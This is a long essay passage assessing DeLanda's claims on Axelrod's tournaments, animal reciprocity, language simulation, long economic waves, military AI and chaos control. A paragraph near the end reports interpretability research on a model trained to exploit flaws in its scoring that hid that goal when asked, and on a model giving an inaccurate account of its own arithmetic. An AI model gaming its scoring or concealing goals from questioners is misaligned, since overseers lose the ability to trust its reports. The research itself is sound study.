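Tit for Tat's success also depended on the tournament's format. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and split the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 possible splits, Tit for Tat won only 11% of the time, while an entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%. When Rapoport and colleagues counted matches won instead of points, Tit for Tat came last. This result seems less damaging, because a trader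 cares about the goods received and not about getting more than the other trader.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test so far in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*. They got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the repeats. Otto Borufsen's entry, which came third in the original, won 31%, so it might have become the famous strategy if the random numbers had been different. When Knight and colleagues added one newer strategy at a time from a library of 209, Tit for Tat still won about 85% of the tournaments.

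Mistakes hurt Tit for Tat much more. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they then alternate between scoring 5 and 0 points, averaging 2.5 instead of 3. Another mistake can turn this into mutual defection, which lasts until a further mistake ends it. In a very long match with rare mistakes, the pair spends equal time in each of the four possible combinations, so each player averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of being reversed, the cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program, which has ways of ending such retaliation, came tenth, above Tit for Tat.

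In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found a different kind of rival. Their zero-determinant strategies look only at the previous round and choose the probability of cooperating so that the two players' long-run scores obey a fixed linear relation, whatever the other player does. Tit for Tat belongs to this class, since it forces equal scores. Others are extortionate. Suppose a player cooperates with these probabilities:

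- 11/13 after both cooperated
- 1/2 after only the other defected
- 7/26 after only the extortioner defected
- 0 after both defected

With the usual payoffs, this player's gain over the 1 point for mutual defection will be three times the other's gain. Against someone who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages about 3.73 points a round, while the victim averages about 1.91. The victim still does better by always cooperating than by always defecting.

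An extortioner can therefore win matches, but two extortioners playing each other end up defecting permanently, as do an extortioner and Tit for Tat. This lowers an extortioner's total score in a mixed field. When Knight and colleagues added zero-determinant strategies to Axelrod's field, most were scattered through the ranking. The overall winner was a generous zero-determinant strategy that forgives some defections, and Tit for Tat came fourth.

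Finally, Knight and colleagues ran all 272 strategies together. Evolutionary algorithms had trained six of the top seven. Two of the six were neural networks, which combined evolution and connectionism as DeLanda had hoped. None of Axelrod's original entries placed higher than 16th. In this larger field, evolutionary search found strategies that the human entrants of 1980 had missed.

### Tit for Tat in animals

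DeLanda reports that biologists using Axelrod's insights had discovered apes playing a version of Tit for Tat in the wild. The finding is much more doubtful than he makes it sound.

Tit for Tat is not evolutionarily stable, because in a population that uses it, an animal that always cooperates does equally well. Such animals can spread by chance until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. *Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, finds little reason to think that computer tournaments are particularly relevant to biology, and questions whether the repeated prisoner's dilemma matches the way animals usually interact. In most laboratory versions of the game, rats largely ended up not cooperating. Blue jays learned to cooperate only when cooperation brought a larger reward whatever their partner did, which removes the dilemma.

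Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, are more favourable. They count any exchange of help as reciprocity if each side's help depends on the other's, and they find good evidence of it in several species. Rats give more food to a partner that has fed them than to one that has not, even after several days. Vampire bats that have gone hungry for a day receive blood mostly from bats they have fed in the past. Only the rats seem close to Tit for Tat, since they rely on their last encounter with a partner, while the bats appear to rely on long-term bonds.

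A later experiment, reported in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* (Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky, 2021), strengthens the evidence for reciprocity in rats. Each rat met four partners on four consecutive days, some helpful and some not. On the fifth day it met one of them again and could give it food, and the amount it gave closely matched the help it had received. *New Study Shows That Birds Form Bonds That Look a Lot Like Friendship* (Shea, 2025) describes twenty years of data in which wild African starlings also helped one another reciprocally.

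The evidence is weaker for apes, DeLanda's own example. *Precise time-matching in chimpanzee allogrooming does not occur after a short delay* reports that, after a short delay, chimpanzees do not precisely match the time they spend grooming a partner to the time that partner spent grooming them. Chimpanzees may still return favours more loosely, as friends do when they help each other for years without keeping score, but that would not make them Tit for Tat players.

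### Simulated speakers

DeLanda thought linguistics had further to go, and wrote that linguists might one day have to test a proposed grammar by showing that it emerges from a simulated population of speakers. His main example is English after the Norman Conquest of 1066, when peasants, without any central plan, turned a group of Germanic dialects into something we would recognise as English. He credits this partly to resistance to French, which is questionable because English had begun to lose its case endings before the Normans arrived. A simulation could help show whether contact between dialects would have been enough to cause the change.

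DeLanda also finds the ingredients of a searching device in the work of sociolinguists such as William Labov. Speakers vary in how they talk, even within one town. Friends and neighbours reward the local forms, while schools punish them. DeLanda argues that Noam Chomsky's idealised uniform community, in which everyone speaks one language equally well, hides this variation. He proposes that common sentence patterns are attractors, and that English may have passed through a bifurcation when its verbs moved from after the object to before it.

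DeLanda gives no model, but a simple one, added here, shows what he may have had in mind. Let *p* be the share of speakers who use the new word order, and suppose each child listens to three speakers at random and adopts the majority pattern. In the next generation the share is

p' = 3p² − 2p³.

A share of 0.4 shrinks to 0.352, then 0.284, and eventually to nothing. A share of 0.6 grows to 0.648, then 0.716, and eventually takes over. Both word orders are therefore attractors. If a fraction *m* of speakers uses the new order regardless of what they hear, and everyone else starts with the old one, the outcome depends on *m*. With *m* = 0.1, the new order spreads to one sixth of the population and stops. Once *m* passes one ninth, the old attractor disappears, which is a bifurcation in DeLanda's sense, and the whole population switches. If each child copied just one speaker, *p* would on average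 stay the same and there would be no attractor, so a linguist would need to find out how children learn.

The linguist James Hurford had already published a simulation of this general kind in 1989, and in the mid-1990s Luc Steels had artificial agents agree on names for objects by playing naming games. Simon Kirby's 2001 model dealt with grammar. It used 25 meanings, each with two parts that could take five values. A simulated speaker expressed randomly chosen meanings, and a learner worked out rules from these examples and became the next speaker. At first the speakers made up random strings. After many generations the strings had parts that matched the parts of the meaning, although Kirby had not written such a grammar into the program.

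This happened because each learner heard strings for only some of the 25 meanings. In a language of 25 unrelated strings, a string that a learner misses is lost. If the strings are built from ten reusable pieces, the learner can reconstruct a missed string, so the regular patterns survive. When some meanings came up much more often than others, the strings for the frequent ones could stay irregular, like "went" in English.

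Kirby's model comes close to the test DeLanda wanted, but each generation had only one speaker and one learner, not the mixed community he thought essential. Kirby also supplied the meanings and the ability to form rules. The model therefore explains how grammatical structure can arise in learners that already have both, but not where such learners come from.

Language models can now simulate speakers who already have a language. In May 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported an experiment in *Science Advances* that used groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, two agents chosen at random each picked a name from a fixed list, earning points if the names matched and losing points otherwise. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a shared name. Some names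 won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference, and a small committed minority could overturn an established name, much as in the model above.

This is a real case of a convention forming without a legislator. But the agents only chose a label, and they had learned from an enormous amount of text by people who follow conventions. A new grammar emerging among agents that had never been exposed to one would be more impressive.

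Tyler notes that DeLanda developed his ideas about language and economics more fully in *A Thousand Years of Nonlinear History* (1997).

### Chomsky and language models

More boldly, DeLanda writes that connectionism seemed "destined to end the domination" of the view of language as based on formal entities and their relations, such as Ferdinand de Saussure's signifiers and Chomsky's rules. He adds that this "formalism" sometimes led to extreme relativism, the idea that each culture divides up experience in its own way. That complaint does not fit Chomsky, who has long argued that all people share an innate capacity for grammar.

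The forecast came true in engineering, where programs that translate or answer questions no longer depend on grammars written by linguists. Researchers disagree about whether this reveals anything about human language. Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach, because they learn complex syntax from text without innate grammatical rules. In the same year Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull replied in effect that the models could just as well learn languages that no human community could have, and that a theory that fits any possible language doesn't explain why human languages are the way they are.

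Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on altered versions. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. Another placed a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb, a rule based on counting that no known human language uses. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently. But in 2025 Imry Ziv, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tried more languages and alterations, and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real language and its impossible counterpart equally easily.

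A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while large models train on trillions. Models trained on child-sized amounts of text still learn a good deal of syntax, which weakens the old argument that children hear too little to learn grammar without innate rules, though it doesn't show that children learn the same way. Piantadosi seems right that rich syntax can be learned without built-in grammar. Chomsky's side also seems right that this doesn't explain the limits on human languages. Generative grammar, the school Chomsky founded, remains a major part of linguistics in 2026.

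### A cycle of fifty years

DeLanda has a similar complaint about economics. Standard models assumed that people have perfect foresight and that no firm can influence prices. He prefers the approach of Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in which firms follow routines. A firm copies its routines imperfectly when it opens a new plant, and this produces variation. Booms, recessions and rival firms act as selection pressures.

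His main example, however, is the System Dynamics National Model, which Jay Forrester's group built at MIT. It produced a cycle of roughly fifty years that its designers had not planned. DeLanda says they were unaware of the literature on Kondratieff cycles, long waves of about that length named after the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff.

Firms that make machines also buy them from one another, which can amplify a rise in demand. Suppose these firms need 300 machines to build 100 a year, and the rest of the economy raises its orders by 10 a year. To meet the new orders, they need 30 more machines. If they want them within three years, they must order an extra 10 a year from their own sector. Total orders have then risen by 20 a year instead of 10, and firms that mistake this for lasting demand will expand even further.

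When capacity catches up, orders for expansion stop, and the sector has far more machines than it needs. It orders very little until the surplus has worn out. The slump is long if machines last around twenty years, and when it ends, the shortage begins again. In DeLanda's terms, the feedback turns a fixed point into a cycle.

This model is probably not bottom-up. DeLanda writes that the cycle emerged from "populations of organizations", but the model uses equations to represent whole sectors of the economy, with a typical decision rule for each sector. A sector in which every firm behaves like the average firm is another case of the ideal zebra. The cycle is still emergent in a weaker sense, because Forrester's group specified how managers order and invest, not how the whole economy should move. Nelson and Winter's 1982 book, which DeLanda cites, would have been a better example because it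 includes simulations of many competing firms with different techniques.

The fifty-year cycle is less well established than DeLanda says. He calls it "unequivocal" in data on output, unemployment, prices and interest rates since the early nineteenth century. Those data cover less than two hundred years, or fewer than four complete cycles, and economists had to reconstruct much of the early data long afterwards. The evidence is best for prices, which rose and fell in long swings before the Second World War but have mostly risen since.

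Another difficulty is that Kondratieff's method may itself have produced the waves he found. He removed a trend from each series and smoothed what was left with a nine-year moving average. In 1927 Eugen Slutsky, who worked at Kondratieff's institute in Moscow, showed that averaging purely random numbers can produce convincing waves. Later work has not settled whether long waves exist. Solomos Solomou rejected them in a 1987 study of growth since 1850, while Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel reported a cycle of 52 or 53 years in world output in 2010. The MIT model can't be used to settle the question, because it shows only that self-ordering could cause such a cycle if one exists.

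### Economies made of agents

Economists have since built the kind of model DeLanda described, in which thousands or millions of separate households and firms follow simple rules. They call this agent-based modelling. Its main weakness is that a model with many adjustable rules can be made to fit almost any past data, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model is right, and forecasting is a harder test. In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published a model of the Austrian economy, built from national accounts and business records, whose forecasts were competitive with those of standard models. Economists at the Bank of Canada have worked with a Canadian version.

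In 2025 the *Journal of Economic Literature*, a mainstream journal, published a review of agent-based models in economics by Robert Axtell and Doyne Farmer, which is a sign of how far the field has come. But they remain a minority approach, and central banks still rely mainly on models with far fewer kinds of agent. DeLanda was right that economists could do without assuming perfect foresight and a single equilibrium, but he seems to have underestimated how hard it would be to choose realistic rules for the agents.

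## The 1991 book and the question of control

DeLanda had already worked out his preference for systems without a central planner in *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), a history of how armies organise people, weapons and information, from Renaissance artillery to satellite reconnaissance. The book also covers artificial intelligence, and DeLanda is far more worried about it there than in the essay.

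### The robot historian

DeLanda asks readers to imagine a future robot writing the history of its own kind. The robot would hardly care that a human put the first motor together. In a passage that the philosopher Nick Land quotes in *Machines and Technocultural Complexity* (1995), it sees people as "industrious insects pollinating an independent species of machine-flowers", needed only until the machines can reproduce by themselves. The robot is more a literary device than a forecast, and it lets DeLanda focus on the conditions in which armies and machines changed rather than on great inventors and generals.

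The robot would trace its ancestry through what DeLanda calls the machinic phylum, "the overall set of self-organizing processes in the universe". He adapted the term from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In *Out of Control* (Pauline, De Landa and Dery, 1993), a *Wired* conversation with Mark Dery and the machine artist Mark Pauline, he gives the example of a hurricane. A hurricane concentrates heat and circulates it through differences in temperature, so it is literally a motor, and hurricanes were assembling themselves long before engineers built motors. DeLanda's conclusion that humans "didn't really invent machines" goes too far, since no steam engine has ever assembled itself. But the example does show that a heat engine can form without a designer, which is enough to support his claim that nature and technology draw on the same processes.

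### Command from the centre

Much of the book is about commanders who want to make every decision and the conditions that make this impossible. When rifles with conoidal bullets made infantry accurate at long range, soldiers in tight formation became easy targets. They had to scatter, so officers could no longer direct each of them and lower ranks had to make some of the decisions. DeLanda thinks the American command in Vietnam forgot this lesson. Commanders demanded more information to be more certain, but the volume of it left them less certain.

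Computers seemed to offer a solution, because they could process the reports. DeLanda argues that the armed forces paid for much of the early electronics industry, including about half of the transistor's development in 1953, and that their money pushed technology towards central control. His clearest example, from the later lecture *Economics, Computers and the War Machine* (DeLanda, 1998), is numerical control, in which a program guides the cutting tool in place of a machinist. In the 1950s the US Air Force paid to develop it, paid for contractors' machines and trained the operators. Numerical control moved the machinist's skill, and the decisions about how to make each part, into the program.

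The pattern has exceptions, and DeLanda recognises some of them. He accepts that the computer would have appeared without the Second World War, only later. The book also discusses ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which had no central controller even though the Pentagon's research agency funded it.

### Advisers and executives

The book's chapter on machine intelligence discusses expert systems, which consist of a knowledge base and an inference engine. Under its Strategic Computing programme, begun in 1983, the Pentagon planned to use such systems in battle management and autonomous vehicles. A system that recommends a target to an officer is an adviser, but if the officer's approval becomes a formality, or someone removes it to save time, the same program has acquired what DeLanda calls "executive capabilities".

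This path eventually leads to what he calls predatory machines, weapons "designed to hunt human beings and destroy them". Warner (1993), reviewing the book in *Technology Review*, describes his two early examples. BRAVE 3000 was a drone that would enter enemy airspace, cause a radar to switch on, and home in on the signal. PROWLER was an unmanned armed vehicle meant to patrol and attack without a remote driver. DeLanda admitted that such weapons needed radical breakthroughs and might be far off.

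DeLanda saw two possible outcomes. In one, armies and companies pool the knowledge of human experts in "knowledge banks" and then use the machines to replace the experts. In a passage that Gareth Branwyn prints with his review on Street Tech, DeLanda warns that expert machines could become "the agents of a process of centralization of unprecedented scale and destructiveness". In the other, the same research produces interfaces that help people think and work together, and so makes "the dream of a people-computer partnership a reality". DeLanda put his hopes in experimenters outside the military, who had some time before armies absorbed the new technology. He told them to build things and not to waste the opportunity on computer viruses.

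Warner was unpersuaded. He thought DeLanda neglected the soldiers whom robots might save, and that the real alternative to high-tech war was war with cruder weapons, not peace. He also suggested that intelligent weapons might be inevitable, because arms races occur throughout evolution. The point about soldiers is serious, though Warner himself concedes that a country might start wars more recklessly if it expected few casualties of its own. The evolutionary argument is weaker, because governments, unlike species, can sign treaties, and most have agreed to give up biological weapons.

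DeLanda still held this view in 2003. In *1000 Years of War*, an interview with the journal CTHEORY, he recalled criticising the drive to take humans "out of the loop" throughout the book and in his only live lecture to the military. He wanted soldiers in the field to have more power to decide than their superiors at the Pentagon. Asked about a drone that had killed six suspected members of al-Qaeda in Yemen, he said that people had guided it remotely and that the threshold of predatory machines was still ahead.

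That answer is right about Yemen but perhaps too reassuring. Harpy, an Israeli drone on sale in the 1990s, circles an area, searches for radar signals and dives on their source without a person choosing the particular target. This is roughly what BRAVE 3000 was supposed to do. Whether Harpy counts as predatory depends on whether attacking a radar station counts as hunting the people inside it.

The distinction between adviser and executive is also harder to maintain than the book implies. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after its computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. Humans were in the loop, but they had very little time and trusted the machine, so a rule that a person must approve each shot would not have saved the Tornado.

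### What changed between the book and the essay

DeLanda's essay keeps the 1991 book's theme of self-organisation and its preference for decentralised systems. The machinic phylum appears only in the closing paragraph, as a name for the "reservoir of possibilities" that attractors and bifurcations provide. The essay drops the robot historian and nearly all the military material, apart from the opening reference to weapons scientists at Los Alamos. DeLanda cites his own book but not Deleuze and Guattari or Michel Foucault, whose work on discipline had shaped the book's account of armies.

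The book and the essay differ in tone, for example in how they present the Prisoner's Dilemma. The book describes how Cold War nuclear strategists used it to reason about whether to strike first, while the essay illustrates it with bank depositors and jungle traders.

The essay contains no warning about intelligent machines. The 1991 book is the right source for citing DeLanda as an early critic of autonomous weapons or of machines that displace human judgment. In the essay he wants neural networks to give simulated creatures more flexible behaviour, and he does not ask what else people might use them for. He may have thought he had already dealt with the danger, or the subject may have seemed out of place in an essay about scientific method.

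### Do nonlinear systems resist control?

The essay's one claim about control is that systems governed by nonlinear dynamics "resist absolute control" by their nature, and that sometimes the machinic phylum "can only be tracked, or followed". DeLanda gives the same reasons he gives against clockwork determinism: outside shocks, chaos and the power of tiny fluctuations near a bifurcation.

Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke had published a counterexample in 1990. A chaotic attractor contains infinitely many unstable cycles, and the system passes close to each of them from time to time. Their method waits until the system comes near the desired cycle, then changes a parameter very slightly so that the next step lands on that cycle, and keeps making such corrections.

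The insect population from the first section shows how this works. At a growth rate of *r* = 3.9 it is chaotic, but it still has an unstable fixed point at about 0.7436. Suppose a manager can alter the growth rate a little each year, perhaps through the food supply. Call the population's distance from the fixed point *d* and the change in the growth rate *δ*. Next year's distance is then roughly

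−1.9*d* + 0.191*δ*,

which is zero if *δ* is about ten times *d*. If this year's population is 0.747, then *d* is 0.0034, and the manager should raise *r* from 3.9 to 3.934. Next year's population will be 0.7435, almost exactly on target. Without the change it would have been 0.7371, nearly twice as far away as before and on the other side.

If the manager can never change *r* by more than 0.05, they first have to wait for the population to wander to within about 0.005 of the fixed point. This may take a century or more, but the corrections after that are tiny. At *r* = 2.5, where there is no chaos, raising the growth rate by the same 0.05 would only move the steady population from 0.6 to 0.608. So the sensitivity that DeLanda counts as an obstacle to control can make it possible to control a system with small adjustments. Physicists had used the method on a chaotically moving magnetic ribbon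 by the end of 1990, and in 1992 Alan Garfinkel and colleagues used a related one to make the beating of rabbit heart tissue more regular.

DeLanda could reply that he only denied *absolute* control. The manager has to measure the population accurately, cannot choose the size at which to hold it, and will lose control of it after a large enough shock. The method also becomes much harder to apply when many variables interact. The manager even "follows" the population in a sense, since he waits for it to reach a size at which he can hold it. But if DeLanda meant only this, his claim is not very informative, because nobody has absolute control over a linear system either. A motor, for instance, has a maximum power. It is more interesting to ask how much control is possible and what it requires, which varies from one nonlinear system to another.

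His own example of what to do instead is evolution, which moves from one attractor to the next without foresight. He suggests that people could do better if simulations gave them a map of the attractors and bifurcations. Such a map would itself be a tool for control. In the previous section's model of changing word order, the old order collapses once committed speakers of the new one exceed a ninth of the population. A government that knew this threshold could work out how many teachers to hire to bring about the change. DeLanda hopes that the map will lead to "a better destiny for humanity" but doesn't say who will have it, which is odd because his 1991 book is about generals who wanted to see everything from headquarters.

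He did later apply the idea to a practical problem, road traffic. In a 1994 talk, which Tyler summarises, he argued that a central traffic controller always works within a larger self-organised system whose critical thresholds determine what happens, and he recommended that vehicles communicate with one another instead. In the 2003 interview he was more cautious about the general principle. He said that too much centralisation poisons a society as too much phosphorus poisons soil, but that only experiment can show how much is too much.

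### Free will near a bifurcation

DeLanda bases his "modicum of free will" on a passage by Ilya Prigogine and Isabelle Stengers. They write that individual initiative is "doomed to insignificance" when a system is far from a bifurcation. Near a bifurcation, an individual or an idea can upset the whole system, but only if it is "dangerous", meaning that it can exploit the nonlinear relations that had kept the old order stable.

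This has a strange consequence if it is meant to be about free will. People who lived in a stable century would have had none, while their grandchildren might acquire some during a revolution. Prigogine and Stengers are describing influence, which is different from free will. A mutation in a virus can change a society without having a will, and a prisoner who decides to forgive his jailer may choose freely and change nothing outside his cell. DeLanda partly recognizes the difficulty when he admits that the same reasoning counts against free will if the population is one of neurons. The argument leads to opposite conclusions depending on which population one picks, so it cannot settle whether people have free will.

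### When surprise is a problem

DeLanda sees it as a strength that neural networks pick out features their trainers have not noticed and that simulations produce results their designers did not expect. This is reasonable in a simulation, where an unexpected result harms nobody and the researcher can run the program again.

It is less attractive in a hospital. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, which was a useful clue to the diagnosis because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than others. The pneumonia detectors often did worse on images from other hospitals, but a trainer who looked only at the original test scores would not have seen this.

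Safety researchers now worry about the same thing in language models, where the hidden feature could be a goal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the internal steps of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer and another computed the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a version that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring of its answers. It avoided revealing this goal when asked, but they found internal mechanisms that served it. Their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

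Good behaviour in tests and a plausible explanation from the model do not show that it will behave well in a new situation. This matters for the book as well as the essay. An officer who doubts an expert system's advice can in principle read the rules that led to it, but a neural network may have no readable rule to check. Keeping a person in the loop achieves little if that person cannot tell when to disagree. DeLanda welcomed neural networks in 1993 for their independence from programmers, but they made the partnership he had wanted in 1991 harder to achieve.

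### Reception

Erik Davis reviewed the book in the *Voice Literary Supplement* in 1992. He admired its range and the way it read Foucault and Deleuze "like pop science", though he found the prose about as elegant as an instruction manual. He took the book to mean that people could free themselves from the machines only by following the machines' lead. Davis republished the review in his newsletter, Burning Shore, in 2024 because the wars in Gaza and Ukraine had made the subject more pressing. In another review, Warner complained of jargon and of "knee-jerk antipathy toward the military".

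Land, who taught philosophy at Warwick, was the most enthusiastic of the academic readers. He called the book a study in the limits of power and thought it quite possibly the most theoretically sophisticated history of information technology in any language. He objected to its preoccupation with the Cold War and to its respect for Japanese state planning, including the "fifth generation" computer project, which he considered a dead end. Land stressed that competition forces armies to decentralise, whatever anyone intends, and he plainly enjoyed the prospect of human authority dissolving. His reading was selective, because DeLanda agreed that competition had this effect but also wanted the soldiers and workers at the bottom to gain control over what they did.

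The essay itself has received little published response. Yuk Hui discussed its title phrase in 2011, and Tyler's bibliography includes a neutral summary. Reviewers of *Philosophy and Simulation* discussed the later, more careful version of the argument. Land's "Cybergothic", which directly follows the essay in the 1998 Routledge volume, mentions the machinic phylum in passing but does not discuss DeLanda's case for simulation.
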